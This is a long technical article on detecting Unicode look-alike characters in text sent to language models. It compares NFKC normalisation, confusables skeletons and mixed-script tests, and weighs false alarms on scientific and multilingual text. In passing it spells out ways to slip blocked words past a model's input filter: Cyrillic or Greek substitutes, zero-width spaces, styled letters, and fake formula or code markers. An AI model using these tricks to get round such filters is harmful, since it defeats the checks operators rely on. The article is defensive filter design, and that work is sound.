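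Most of the conflicts disappear if a filter applies NFKC and then the complete table. NFKC turns bold 𝐈 into an ordinary I, which the table turns into l. The table alone would also turn bold 𝐈 into l. The styled zeros and ones also come out the same either way, because the table has entries for the ordinary digits too. Of the 31 characters, only the long s comes out differently, as s after NFKC and as f without it.

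The difference can still defeat a keyword rule. paultendo considers the user name "ſteve", which becomes "steve" if the software applies NFKC first but "fteve" if it uses the skeleton alone. paultendo argues that neither result lets an impostor through, because the software flags the name either way. That is true of software that rejects any name containing a listed character, but a rule that searches the converted text for "steve" misses "fteve".

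For a filter in front of a language model, s is probably also the more useful reading, because models are trained on digitised old books in which ſ regularly stands for s. The filter should therefore apply NFKC before the table. If the table comes first, it turns ſ into f, which NFKC then leaves unchanged.

### Where to convert capitals

Keyword rules usually ignore the difference between capital and small letters, but the skeleton keeps it, so a filter has to convert text to lower case at some point. Ergo's developers compute the skeleton first and convert to lower case afterwards, because they say the reverse order would lose information about which characters look alike.

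The word "paypaI" ends in a capital I. The skeleton turns the I into l, which gives "paypal". If the filter converts the word to lower case first, the I becomes an i. The table does not merge i with l, so the word remains "paypai" and the filter misses it.

Ergo's order has a disadvantage of its own for keyword rules. When someone writes "CIRCLE" in ordinary capitals, the skeleton changes only the I, replacing it with l. Conversion to lower case then gives "clrcle", which does not match "circle". A filter that relied on this order alone would miss an unaltered word written in capitals.

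The table below compares three arrangements. In each one, the filter treats the blocked word in the same way as the message.

| Message contains | Blocked word | NFKC, then lower case | NFKC, skeleton, then lower case | NFKC, lower case, then skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "paypal" with one Cyrillic а | paypal | missed | caught | caught |
| "paypaI" with a capital I | paypal | missed | caught | missed |
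| "CIRCLE" in ordinary capitals | circle | caught | missed | caught |
| "ſteve" with a long s | steve | caught | caught | caught |
| "modern" | modem | no match | false match | false match |

No single arrangement catches all four blocked words, but the two that use the skeleton catch them all between them. A filter can therefore make both copies of a message and flag it if either matches. This roughly doubles the work, which is still little compared with running a language model, and produces the false matches of both copies. An operator could instead make a single copy by treating i as a look-alike of l, but then the filter would be unable to distinguish many more pairs of ordinary words.

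paultendo's survey shows that established software rarely uses NFKC in this way. None of the systems in it applies NFKC as a step of the look-alike check. The Chrome browser follows the standard and uses NFD. Rust converts the names in programs to NFC, because its designers wanted mathematicians to be able to use two styles of the letter pi for different quantities. The name service of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum also uses NFC, and checks for look-alikes at a separate stage. All these systems protect people who read names, so their choices are weak evidence about what works best for a filter in front of a language model.

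### How large the table is

paultendo counted about 6,565 entries in the table and reduced them to 613 for namespace-guard. The difference is easy to misunderstand, because NFKC accounts for only a small part of it. The library protects names written in Latin letters, so paultendo first kept only the entries that replace one character with one Latin letter or digit. About 1,400 remained. The other 5,000 or so concern characters whose prototypes are longer or lie outside that range, such as the Greek psi.

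paultendo then removed 797 entries for characters that NFKC already converts. For 766 of these NFKC produces a usable result without a conflict, and the other 31 are the conflicts described above. That left 605 entries, to which paultendo added eight by hand for letters missing from the table. The short list is suitable for English user names after NFKC. It would not help a filter protect a blocked word in Greek or Armenian, and it has no entry for m because the replacement has two letters.

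The counts are for Unicode 16.0 and are not directly comparable with others. The disarm library, which uses data from version 17.0, contains about 2,063 mappings into Latin and 1,369 into Cyrillic. Its Latin total is higher than paultendo's 1,400 partly because it includes replacements that paultendo's selection leaves out, such as two apostrophes for a quotation mark.

Version 18.0 changed the table more than usual. In May, *Unicode 18.0 Beta Review Opens for Feedback* (Constable, 2026) announced "significant revisions" to the data. According to the Unicode Consortium's notes for reviewers, the new version corrects some entries, adds others and removes many lines that the skeleton procedure never used. Those lines were for characters that NFD replaces in step 1, such as the Kelvin sign, which becomes an ordinary K before the software consults the table.

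Removing these lines makes no difference to software that follows the standard, but it can affect programs that skip the first step, normalisation. paultendo found several that look up each character directly, including confusable_homoglyphs, a Python library that some websites use to check new user names. If its developers rebuild its data from version 18.0 and still do not normalise the input, it may stop recognising characters that it recognised before. The number of lines is therefore a poor guide to how much the table covers, because the file can get shorter while a correct skeleton detects more look-alikes.

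## Detecting words that mix scripts

A skeleton exposes a look-alike letter only if the confusables table has an entry for it. A script check doesn't need an entry, because Unicode gives each character a script value regardless of its appearance. If "paypal" contains a Cyrillic letter, a filter can flag the word without knowing that the letter resembles a Latin "a".

### Script sets

The simplest check would look up each character's script and flag every word that has more than one. It would fail on ordinary text, because Japanese words often combine scripts, and all scripts share the digits and most punctuation. Unicode therefore gives these shared characters the script value Common. Most combining accents have the value Inherited, which means they take on the script of the letter they modify.

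The script value Common is too broad for some characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025) gives the example of ー, a mark that lengthens vowels in Japanese. Its script is Common, so a check that accepted every Common character would accept it in the middle of a Latin word, where it looks like a dash. A second property, Script_Extensions, lists the scripts that use a character, which for this mark are Hiragana and Katakana, the two Japanese syllabaries.

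The security standard bases its test on the second property. A character's augmented script set is its Script_Extensions value with two changes:

- Common and Inherited become ALL, the set of all scripts.
- Characters from writing systems that combine scripts gain an entry for the whole system. Hiragana and Katakana characters both gain "Japanese", for example, and Latin letters gain Hntl, the code for traditional Chinese characters combined with Latin.

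A word's resolved script set, R, contains the scripts that appear in the augmented set of every character. For a word of n characters with augmented sets A₁ to Aₙ, it is the intersection

R = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

The word is mixed-script if R is empty and single-script otherwise. When the first a of "paypal" is Cyrillic, p has the set {Latin, Hntl} and а has the set {Cyrillic}. These sets share no element, so R is empty whatever the other four letters are. The Japanese string ねガ also combines two scripts, but its characters have the sets {Hiragana, Japanese} and {Katakana, Japanese}, so R is {Japanese} and the string is single-script.

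Davis and Suignard apply the test to six versions of the word "Circle". The last two columns below add the effect of the two conversions from the previous section.

| Version of "Circle" | Resolved script set | Script test | NFKC gives "Circle" | Skeleton is "Circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Latin | {Latin, Hntl} | passes | yes | yes |
| All Cyrillic | {Cyrillic} | passes | no | yes |
| Latin with three Cyrillic letters | empty | flagged | no | yes |
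| Latin with the digit 1 for l | {Latin, Hntl} | passes | no | yes |
| Latin C, then mathematical sans-serif letters | {Latin, Hntl} | passes | yes | yes |
| All mathematical sans-serif letters | ALL | passes | yes | yes |

The script test flags only one of the five altered versions, while the skeleton matches all of them. But the script test can catch letters that are missing from the table. If someone replaces the c with an unlisted letter that belongs only to another script, R is still empty. The test also works without a blocked word to compare against.

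New characters cause fewer problems for this check than for the look-alike table. Unicode gives unassigned code points the script Unknown, which is not in a Latin letter's set of scripts. A filter with old data will therefore flag a Latin word that contains a newly added letter, though the flag may be wrong. Operators still need to update the data because Unicode sometimes corrects script values. The current list of characters that several scripts share, the Unicode Consortium's *ScriptExtensions-18.0.0.txt* (2026), dates from August.

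### The six restriction levels

Some mixtures of scripts are normal, so the standard defines six levels of strictness. Each level in this table accepts everything the levels above it accept.

| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | basic English letters, digits and punctuation | "paypal" |
| 2. Single Script | any single-script string | "ѕсоре", all Cyrillic |
| 3. Highly Restrictive | Latin with Japanese, Chinese or Korean | "Chicago에", Korean for "in Chicago" |
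| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Latin with one other recommended script, except Cyrillic or Greek | "HTTPसर्वर", Hindi for "HTTP server" |
| 5. Minimally Restrictive | any mixture of scripts | "Toys-Я-Us" |
| 6. Unrestricted | characters outside the set allowed in names | "Circle" in mathematical letters |

The sixth level matters only in a system that restricts which characters a name may contain. A filter for general text doesn't restrict characters, so the last two levels are the same for it.

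Recommended scripts are those in widespread everyday use. The fourth level excludes Cyrillic and Greek because, according to the Unicode Consortium, they share many letter shapes with Latin. Someone replacing a letter in an English word can choose from many Cyrillic look-alikes but hardly any in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi.

This exclusion is itself a short closed list, and it omits Armenian, although the Armenian letter օ looks like a Latin o. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, kept a separate check to catch names such as "gօօgle", where both o's are Armenian. Chromium later moved from the fourth level to the third, which made several special rules of this kind unnecessary. The change had little downside because the main domain registries already refused most such mixtures. Shin proposed the same change for Firefox in *IDN script mixing policy*.

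The third level is probably also the better starting point for a filter in front of a language model. It accepts "Chicago에", which the bare script test would flag, but still flags Latin-script words that contain Armenian letters. It also flags "HTTPसर्वर", so an operator with many Hindi-speaking users may want to add an exception for Devanagari.

### Words that pass the test

A check for mixed scripts misses a word written entirely in one foreign script. Xudong Zheng demonstrated this with a domain name in Cyrillic letters. According to CIO, it looked virtually identical to apple.com in Chrome, Firefox and Opera on Windows and Linux, and the browsers' checks for mixed scripts did not apply to it. Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm* acknowledges the same weakness, using the all-Cyrillic "ѕсоре" as its example.

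The standard also defines a test for these whole-script confusables. In principle, software collects every string that has the same skeleton as the word and checks whether any of them is written entirely in a different script. But the table links so many Latin and Cyrillic letters that the test flags many ordinary words. Chromium turned off such a check because it would have blocked рф, the Cyrillic ending for Russian domains, and the German word "bücher" (books).

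After Zheng's demonstration, Chrome added a narrower check. According to Chromium, it applies only if every letter of a name belongs to a set of known look-alikes and the domain ending does not match the script. Chrome therefore shows the all-Cyrillic "аррӏе" in encoded form when it comes before .com.

A chat message has no domain ending, but a filter could check the script of the neighbouring words instead. It would flag an English question about the Russian word "сахар" (sugar), because all five letters have Latin look-alikes. Comparing skeletons with the blocked words would avoid this false alarm, but that comparison also relies on the look-alike table. If a word is entirely Cyrillic and the table lacks one of its letters, both checks miss it.

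Mathematical letters pass the mixed-script check for a different reason. Their script is Common, so their augmented script set is ALL, and intersecting it with the sets of the other characters in a word rules out no scripts. NFKC normalization closes this gap by replacing them with ordinary letters.

The filter should apply NFKC before the script test, because styled letters can also hide a mixture. If the C in the fifth version of "Circle" were Cyrillic, R would be {Cyrillic} and the word would pass. After NFKC, the other five letters would be Latin, so R would be empty and the test would flag the word. In rare cases, NFKC creates a mixture. The symbol ㎂, for microamperes, is a single Common character, but NFKC splits it into a Greek μ and a Latin A.

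The script test misses substitutions within Latin, such as "Circ1e" and "paypaI". The skeleton catches these two, but neither check catches a substitution that uses a Latin look-alike that the table lacks.

Numbers also need a separate check. The Bengali digit four, ৪, looks like an 8, and a number that combines it with ordinary digits counts as single-script because ordinary digits are Common. The standard's test for mixed numbers finds the zero in each digit's number system and flags the string if those zeros differ. A number written entirely in Bengali digits passes, as it should, since Bengali speakers write such numbers every day.

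### Cutting a message into words

Software can test a user name as a single unit, but it has to divide a message into words first. *Confusable Detection*, the documentation for the translit software library, shows that a script check on "Hello Мир" finds both Latin and Cyrillic. Each word uses only one script, but the characters in the whole string have no script in common. Adding characters can only shrink the set of shared scripts, so a test of the whole message would catch every mixed word. It would also flag every message that contains a Russian word next to an English one.

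The Unicode Consortium publishes default rules for finding word boundaries. They suit the script test fairly well, with some exceptions:

- **Letters** stay together even if their scripts differ, which the test requires. The rules mention that a cut at each change of script can help with Korean, where the ending for "in" attaches directly to "Chicago". For this test it would be disastrous. The altered "paypal" would become p, а and ypal, and all three pieces would pass.
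- **Hyphens** separate words. "XML-документы" (XML documents) becomes one Latin word and one Cyrillic word, so it passes.
- **Digits** join the letters beside them. "Circ1e" remains one word, and the filter can compare its skeleton with "Circle".
- **Full stops and colons** join words if there are letters directly on both sides. This keeps "example.com" whole, but a missing space turns "Hello.Привет" into one mixed-script word. A filter can avoid the false alarm by also cutting at these marks before the script test.
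- **Chinese characters** each count as a separate word, so Latin letters next to them never form a mixed word.

A zero-width space also separates words under these rules. Someone could insert one where a word's script changes, so the filter should delete invisible characters before it looks for word boundaries.

Program code must be cut into smaller chunks, because programmers join words without spaces. A Russian programmer might use the name HTTPЗапрос for an HTTP request. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) recommends cutting names at changes between small and capital letters and at certain punctuation marks, including underscores. HTTP and Запрос then pass as separate chunks. But every extra cut makes it easier for a whole-script confusable to pass. For example, the letters of HTTP all have Cyrillic look-alikes, so an attacker could write that part entirely in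 Cyrillic and add the English word "Request". The uncut name would be mixed-script, but its two chunks would each pass. The skeleton of the uncut name would still reveal the substitution.

The same document limits warnings to mixtures that could mislead a reader. A mixed chunk counts as "confusing" only if it has the same skeleton as some string that uses just one of its scripts. "Строкa" with a Latin a at the end is confusing because the all-Cyrillic word looks the same. Δt causes no warning because it is "visibly mixed-script": Δ resembles no Latin letter, and t resembles no Greek one. Leroy (2022), in *Mixed-script detection in identifier chunks*, points out that dρ does cause a warning, because the table treats the Greek ρ as a look-alike of p.

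This refinement would remove some false alarms, but it would also make the script test depend on the confusables table. If the table lacks a look-alike, the software may find no matching single-script string, class the word as visibly mixed, and let it pass. A language model may also understand a word that looks odd to a person. A filter meant to cover gaps in the table should therefore flag visibly mixed words too, perhaps with a short list of exceptions such as Δt.

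### The test in pseudocode

The following procedure flags words that exceed the third restriction level:

```
function exceeds_level_3(word):
    sets = augmented script set of each character in word
    if the intersection of sets is not empty:
        return false      # single-script

    rest = the sets that do not contain Latin
    if the intersection of rest contains
            Japanese, Korean or Chinese-with-Bopomofo:
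        return false      # Latin with an East Asian system

    return true

text = NFKC(message)
delete invisible characters from text
for each word in split_into_words(text):
    if exceeds_level_3(word):
        flag word
```

Bopomofo is a set of phonetic signs that Taiwanese schools use alongside Chinese characters. The function returns false for "Chicago에" because, although the first intersection is empty, the only set without Latin is {Hangul, Korean}. It returns true for the altered "paypal" because the only set without Latin is {Cyrillic}.

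A flag is weak evidence that the writer meant to evade the filter. Leroy describes how a programmer editing a Russian word with the wrong keyboard layout can leave a Latin a at the end without noticing. Russian speakers who chat with a language model presumably make the same mistake. An operator can send a flagged word for a closer check, such as a skeleton comparison or a guard classifier, and block the message only if that check also finds a problem.

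## False alarms on mathematics, science and multilingual text

The letters a filter most needs to check also appear in ordinary, honest text. Physicists use Greek letters for quantities, biologists use them in protein names, and Russian speakers attach Latin abbreviations to Russian words. Di Cristofaro notes that look-alike letters are widespread on social media, where people and brands use typefaces to build an identity. If a rule treats every such letter as suspicious, most of the messages it blocks will be innocent.

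### Eight honest examples

The table below shows the results of applying NFKC, folding and the mixed-script test to eight pieces of ordinary text. TNFα is a protein involved in inflammation, and NF-κB is a group of proteins that switch genes on and off. The symbol for a micrometre appears twice because its first letter can be either of two characters. Δx is a change in the quantity x, and ρν is a liquid's density multiplied by its kinematic viscosity. МоскваTV is an invented channel name that adds a Latin suffix to the Russian word for Moscow. Toys-Я-Us comes from the Unicode security standard.

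The folding column assumes a list that changes α, ν and ρ to a, v and p but leaves Δ, μ and Я unchanged. The script test runs after NFKC normalization and splits words at hyphens.

| Text | After NFKC | After folding | Mixed-script test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNFα | unchanged | TNFa | flagged |
| NF-κB | unchanged | NF-ĸB | "κB" flagged |
| µm, with the micro sign | μm, with a Greek mu | μm | flagged |
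| μm, with a Greek mu | unchanged | μm | flagged |
| Δx | unchanged | Δx | flagged |
| ρν | unchanged | pv | passes |
| МоскваTV | unchanged | MocĸвaTV | flagged |
| Toys-Я-Us | unchanged | Toys-Я-Us | passes in three parts |

The script test flags six of the eight. Toys-Я-Us passes only because its hyphens divide it into three words, each in one script. As a single string, it would exceed the third and fourth restriction levels. The security standard lists it with Teχ and Ωmega as examples of names acceptable only at the fifth level. Teχ and Ωmega have no hyphens, so a filter set to the third level would flag both.

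Folding causes far fewer false alarms here, because "TNFa" triggers a rule only if the operator has blocked that word. The exception is ρν, which passes the script test because both letters are Greek but folds to "pv". If a company has blocked PV as the abbreviation of a rival's product, an engineer's question about viscosity that contains ρν would trigger the rule. Longer blocked words are less likely to cause accidental matches.

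Folding can turn the Greek κ into ĸ, an obsolete Latin letter that IANA, the organisation that coordinates internet names and numbers, lists as identical to both κ and the Cyrillic к. A folded word can therefore be entirely in Latin script and still not be something an English speaker would type.

### How NFKC creates mixed words in formulas

Equation editors often use Unicode's mathematical letters instead of ordinary ones. As Common characters, these are compatible with any script, but NFKC turns a mathematical italic alpha into an ordinary Greek α, which is not compatible with Latin. A formula that passed the script test in its original form can then fail it:

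| Text | Script test before NFKC | Script test after NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| 𝛼𝑥, both mathematical italic | passes | flagged, Greek and Latin |
| ℏω, a photon's energy | passes | flagged, Latin and Greek |
| µm, with the micro sign | passes | flagged, Greek and Latin |
| αx, in ordinary letters | flagged | flagged |

In the second row, ℏ is the symbol for a physical constant. It too has the script value Common, but NFKC replaces it with ħ, a Latin letter used in Maltese.

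The micro sign behaves the same way. UnicodeFYI's *MICRO SIGN vs GREEK SMALL LETTER MU* lists its script as Common and the Greek mu's as Greek. According to *U+00B5 "µ" Micro Sign Unicode Character*, the micro sign has a compatibility decomposition to the Greek letter, so NFKC converts it. Before NFKC, a filter would flag "μm" written with the Greek letter but pass the identical-looking "µm" written with the micro sign. After NFKC, it would flag both.

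These results occur because the Unicode Consortium assigns script values according to ordinary use, without accounting for mathematical, scientific and phonetic notation. Under its rules, a Greek letter's use as a mathematical constant in Latin text is not enough reason to give that letter the script value Common. The consortium also warns developers that such uses exist and that software has to support them where necessary. The script test also flags the dictionary pronunciation of "think", /θɪŋk/, because the International Phonetic Alphabet borrows θ from Greek.

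Running the script test before NFKC would avoid the false alarms in the first three rows. But styled letters can hide a Cyrillic letter from a test on the original text, as described in the previous section. A filter can run the test both before and after NFKC, and excuse a word if it passes the first time and mixes only Latin and Greek the second time. It would then accept 𝛼𝑥, ℏω and µm but still flag a styled "Circle" with a Cyrillic C. The script test would miss a styled word with a Greek substitute, so the filter should still compare the word's folded form with the blocked words. αx and TNFα in ordinary letters would still be flagged, and need some other exception.

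### The base rate

Because deliberate substitutions are rare, nearly all of a rule's alarms can be false even if it rarely flags ordinary text. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose that 100 of a million messages contain substituted letters, and that a script test catches 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 999,900 messages, which is 19,998 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

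95 / (95 + 19,998) ≈ 0.5%

Now suppose the filter raises an alarm only if the folded word also matches a blocked term, and that this reduces false alarms to 0.01% of the innocent messages, or about 100. The share becomes

95 / (95 + 100) ≈ 49%

If a person spent one minute on each alarm, the first rule would require about 335 hours of work and the second a little over three. Catching all 100 substitutions instead of 95 would hardly change either percentage. Almost all the improvement comes from the lower rate of false alarms.

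The second calculation assumes that folding restores all 95 words, which is optimistic. If the list of look-alikes lacked some of the characters and the filter matched only 60, the share of correct alarms would fall to about 38% and 40 messages would get through. The share also depends heavily on how common substitutions are. If there were 10 such messages per million instead of 100, and the filter caught 95% of them, about 9% of the second rule's alarms would be correct.

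Real rates will differ from these, and a filter on a chemistry tutor will raise more false alarms than one on a shop's help desk. The security standard warns that its tests for look-alikes in other scripts are likely to flag many legitimate strings. It gives no rates, and a rate for domain names would not apply to chat messages.

An operator can measure its filter's false-alarm rate on a sample of harmless messages from its own users. If a test of n messages produces no false alarms, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 messages without a false alarm. The sample should include formulas, code and every language the service supports, because a test on everyday English messages would show little about the rate for other kinds of text.

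### A short list or the full table

An operator can reduce false matches by folding fewer characters. A short list might contain only the Cyrillic and Greek letters that closely resemble English ones, whereas the full confusables table also changes digits, punctuation and the letter m.

Measurements of visual similarity seem to support a short list. paultendo's *Who does confusable detection actually protect?* refers to a scan of 1,418 pairs from the table in 230 fonts. Software drew both characters of each pair and scored how alike the images were. Only 49 pairs (3.5%) scored as highly similar on average across the fonts.

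However, average similarity can hide the fonts in which two characters look identical. In the same scan, 82 pairs were identical pixel for pixel in at least one font, yet at least 33 of them did not count as highly similar on average. A person who reads a message in one of those fonts cannot see the substitution, even if the characters look different in other fonts. A low average is therefore a poor reason to remove a pair from a list that protects readers.

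For mathematics, the choice of cut-off makes a large difference. paultendo also gives average visual distances for several Greek letters and their Latin counterparts, where a lower number means a closer resemblance:

| Greek letter | Latin letter | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| ο (omicron) | o | 0.035 |
| ν (nu) | v | 0.301 |
| ρ (rho) | p | 0.503 |
| χ (chi) | x | 0.536 |

A list with a cut-off of 0.1 would keep omicron and drop ν, ρ and χ. This would suit scientists, who use those three letters all the time but almost never use omicron, because readers can't tell it from an o. The engineer's ρν would no longer match "PV".

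A person would notice the first letter of "ρaypal" at once, but a language model can probably still read the word in a sentence. A list limited to close look-alikes therefore leaves a larger gap in a model's input filter than in a browser's checks. The full table is the better choice when the filter only compares folded words with a modest number of blocked terms, provided that troublesome entries such as the one for m are removed first. If an operator wants to flag every listed character regardless of the word around it, only a short list is practical, and even that would flag nearly every Russian message.

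### Flagging or rewriting

Folding look-alike characters does little harm if the filter does it only in its own copy of the message, but it can ruin the text if the model receives the folded version. For example, the pressure p at depth h in a liquid of density ρ is p = ρgh. Folding replaces ρ with p, giving p = pgh, which uses one letter for two quantities. A student who asked a chatbot to explain the formula would get an explanation of the altered version, with no sign that the filter had caused the mistake.

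According to the translit library's documentation, its filter for language-model input turns the Russian word "Москва" into "mocĸвa", so the developers recommend using the folded text only for matching.

Some programs use a cruder method, which splits accented letters into their parts and then deletes everything outside ASCII. In translit's example, the Russian greeting "Привет мир" becomes a single space. A keyword rule applied to that result would raise no false alarms about Russian, but only because the Russian text has been deleted. The method does not help with substitutions either. If the first a of "paypal" is Cyrillic, deleting it leaves "pypal", which a rule for "paypal" misses.

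Flagging leaves the text intact. If a flag only sends the message to a slower check, the user may notice only a delay, but if the flag blocks the message, a researcher who asks about TNFα cannot use the service.

### Folding only some words

A filter can also fold only words that already contain a Latin letter. It would fold the altered "paypal", TNFα and МоскваTV but leave ordinary Russian and Greek words alone, which prevents some accidental matches. If the filter folded every word, the Russian word "сор" (litter) would become "cop", and a rule against the English word would block a Russian message about cleaning the streets. Selective folding avoids this match and the one between ρν and "PV", because neither "сор" nor ρν contains a Latin letter.

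Selective folding misses words written entirely in another script, such as the Cyrillic "ѕсоре". An operator with many Russian-speaking users might accept these misses for short blocked words, which are the most likely to collide with Russian words, and fold everything when checking for longer ones. Running the dictionary check described earlier on a Russian word list will reveal most of the collisions.

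The right direction for folding depends on the language of the blocked word. By default, translit replaces look-alikes with Latin letters, but it can also replace them with Cyrillic ones. Its documentation shows a Russian phrase for the Bank of Russia with Latin letters in the second word, and folding towards Cyrillic restores the normal spelling. A filter that covers both English and Russian terms can fold one copy of the text in each direction, or it can compare skeletons, which works for both languages.

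The Python library confusable_homoglyphs also lets its user choose a preferred script. DOKK's manual page for the library, *confusable_homoglyphs*, gives the example "paρa", in which the library reports the Greek ρ if Latin is the preferred script. That suits a website where Greek letters are unusual, but on a physics forum the same setting would flag almost every formula that contains a ρ.

### Exceptions for formulas, code and digits

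Many formulas need no exception. People who write in LaTeX, a typesetting language popular with scientists, type the Greek letter alpha as \alpha, in plain English letters, so neither folding nor the script test affects it. Problems arise when someone copies a formula from a finished document or types the Greek letter directly.

An operator could exempt text marked as a formula or code from the mixed-script flag, but the filter should still compare all folded words in that text with the blocked terms. Anyone can put formula or code markers around an ordinary sentence, and a language model will still read it. A complete exemption would therefore let a sender who knew about it use any blocked word.

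A list of permitted scientific words is safer because it excuses only those exact words. It could contain TNFα, κB, μm and Δx, plus any others that often cause false alarms for the operator. If the operator stores the list in NFKC form, the entry for μm covers both versions of the first letter. The list will never be complete, since researchers keep naming things, but a missing entry only sends an innocent word to a closer check. That is less harmful than a gap in a list of look-alikes, which lets a blocked word through.

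Digits require a similar choice. The confusables table changes 0 and 1 into letters, so the language model name "Llama-3.1-70B" has the skeleton "Llarna-3.l-7OB". To preserve model names, version numbers and quantities, translit leaves digits alone, so its filter misses "Circ1e".

A compromise is to fold a digit only when it has a letter on both sides. This catches "Circ1e" and leaves "3.1", "70B" and "gpt-4o" unchanged. It would still change the first 1 in the flu virus name H1N1, but "HlN1" is unlikely to match anything on a list of blocked words. The rule misses substituted digits at the beginning or end of a word, so operators who expect those also need to check a second copy of the text with all the digits folded.

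### The burden on people who write in other scripts

An overall false alarm rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose that 5% of a service's messages come from people who mix Russian and English, and that a script test flags 30% of those messages but only 0.5% of the rest. The overall rate is about 2%, the same as in the earlier calculation, but a message from the bilingual group is 60 times as likely to be flagged as any other message. An operator that tests the filter mainly in English would not notice this difference, so it should measure the rate separately for each language.

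These users may also find it harder to work around a false alarm. An English speaker whose message is rejected can rephrase it in plain letters, but someone who puts a Russian ending on an English product name is using a normal form of the language and would have to write less naturally to satisfy the filter. Di Cristofaro describes a wider lack of reliable tools for non-Latin scripts, and difficulties with text that mixes them with Latin.

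The same people may also get less protection. paultendo argues that software based on the confusables table treats other scripts as a source of attacks on readers of Latin script and neglects attacks on everyone else. The security standard gives this argument some support, since its editors write that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia "need special attention" and that scripts in limited use have not been a priority in the search for look-alikes.

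paultendo's main example does not support the argument, however. paultendo claims that software following the standard would miss a Greek omicron in a Russian word. But the table maps both the Greek and the Cyrillic letter to a Latin o, so "сор" has the skeleton "cop" whichever of the two it contains. Comparing the skeletons reveals the substitution, and the script test would flag the mixture as well. A later addition to the same article acknowledges that the table already links look-alikes among Latin, Cyrillic and Greek through their shared prototypes.

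The article is more convincing about look-alike pairs between non-Latin scripts. paultendo compared 22,581 characters from 12 scripts and found 248 such pairs that no existing standard covers. A filter that protects words in those scripts therefore starts with a less complete list than one that protects English.

The scan may also help reduce false alarms. Of the 66 two-script combinations it covered, 30 produced no similar pairs, and paultendo suggests that software can safely allow those mixtures without checking for look-alikes. That is reasonable when the aim is to protect a human reader. An operator who relaxes the script test in a language model's input filter should first use harmless words to check how well the model reads these combinations.

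## Why a closed list of look-alikes leaves gaps

A list of look-alikes is closed if the filter treats every character outside it as harmless. Folding and skeleton comparison leave an unlisted look-alike unchanged, so the altered word still doesn't match the keyword rule. Such lists usually start from the confusables table, whose maintainers say they are still searching for more entries.

### How the Unicode Consortium compiled its table

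Davis and Suignard describe several sources of candidate look-alikes. Erik van der Poel ran a program over many fonts to find characters with identical glyphs within a font, and Davis later did the same for Windows and Macintosh fonts. Volunteers from Google, IBM, Microsoft and other companies contributed more lists, with help from native speakers of languages with different writing systems. The compilers also drew on Unicode's compatibility mappings, which NFKC applies.

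They then examined the candidates in the interface fonts of major operating systems and in the specimen glyphs printed in the Unicode standard. They dropped a pair only if the two characters always looked different at common sizes, both within a font and across fonts. Finally, they added the pairs that follow by transitivity.

This is a generous test for any pair that reaches it. Most gaps therefore probably involve characters that nobody proposed.

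### Where the gaps come from

The compilers focused on characters that Unicode recommends for names and paid less attention to obsolete letters, technical symbols and scripts in limited use. That focus is sensible for domain names, which exclude most of the other characters, but a chatbot accepts all of them.

A closed list also depends on which fonts its compilers examined. It can miss two characters that look different in every interface font but identical in a font the compilers did not examine. Text sent to a language model has no font, so how characters look in any set of fonts is only an indirect guide to what the model can read.

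New versions of Unicode add characters that someone has to compare with the existing ones. Version 18.0 added about 13,000. Most are unlikely to resemble Latin letters, since 11,328 of them belong to Seal, an old form of Chinese writing. But the standard now has about 173,000 characters, which form roughly 15 billion pairs, too many for any group of volunteers to check. A filter also misses any look-alikes added to the table since its copy was last updated.

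The table can replace one character with several, as when m becomes "rn", but it can't match one sequence of characters with another, even when the two look alike. Davis and Suignard give the example of the Tamil word "shri", which people can write with either of two letters. The letters normally look quite different, but on some very common platforms the two spellings of "shri" look exactly the same. An entry that merged the two letters everywhere would cause false matches in many other Tamil words.

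Finally, similarity is a matter of degree. ICANN, which oversees the domain name system, compiled *String Similarity Evaluation Data for the New gTLD* (2025) to help assess proposed domain endings. It asked specialists in each script to grade pairs of characters on five levels, from identical to distinct, and to give reasons. Some pairs look alike only in certain fonts. Others look alike only when underlined, because the line can hide a small mark below a letter. Specialists in two scripts sometimes graded the same pair differently, and ICANN had to reconcile their answers. A panel of people makes the final decision about each proposed ending. A table that records only whether two characters match needs a cutoff on this scale, and any cutoff will leave out some usable look-alikes.

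### Three searches for missing entries

Researchers have tried to find missing look-alikes automatically. Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues (2019), in *ShamFinder*, compared characters pixel by pixel. Deng, Linsky and Wright (2020), in *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, trained a neural network for the task. In 2026, paultendo used software called confusable-vision, described in *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*.

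| Search | Characters compared | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShamFinder | 52,457, with each other | at most 4 of 1,024 pixels differ | 13,208 pairs |
| Deng and colleagues | 116,294, with each other | network's similarity score above 0.93 | 8,452 characters not in the table |
| confusable-vision | 12,555, with a–z and 0–9 | image similarity of at least 0.7 | 793 pairs not in the table |

The three totals are not comparable, because each search used different characters and a different test.

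ShamFinder covers characters that domain names may contain. Suzuki and colleagues drew each one as a black-and-white image of 32 × 32 pixels in GNU Unifont, a font with very wide coverage. They then counted the pixels that differed between two images:

Δ = Σ |I₁(i, j) − I₂(i, j)|

I(i, j) is 1 or 0 depending on the colour of the pixel in row i and column j, so identical images have Δ = 0. Two characters counted as look-alikes if Δ was 4 or less. The comparison took 10.9 hours on one server.

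To check this limit, the researchers paid people online to rate pairs of characters from 1 (very distinct) to 5 (very confusing). Pairs that differed by four pixels averaged 3.57, and those that differed by five averaged 2.57. In a second test, samples from ShamFinder's list and from the confusables table both had a median rating of 4, though ShamFinder's had the higher average. The second test gave ShamFinder an advantage, because participants saw the characters in the same font that the researchers had used to select its pairs.

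Most of ShamFinder's list has little to do with English words, since 8,787 of its 12,686 characters are Korean syllables. It contains 351 look-alikes for the lowercase Latin letters, compared with 141 in the part of the confusables table that domain names can use. The letter e has 26 look-alikes instead of 3. But many of the additions are accented letters, and a filter can handle most of those without a list by separating each letter from its accent and deleting the accent in its own copy of the text.

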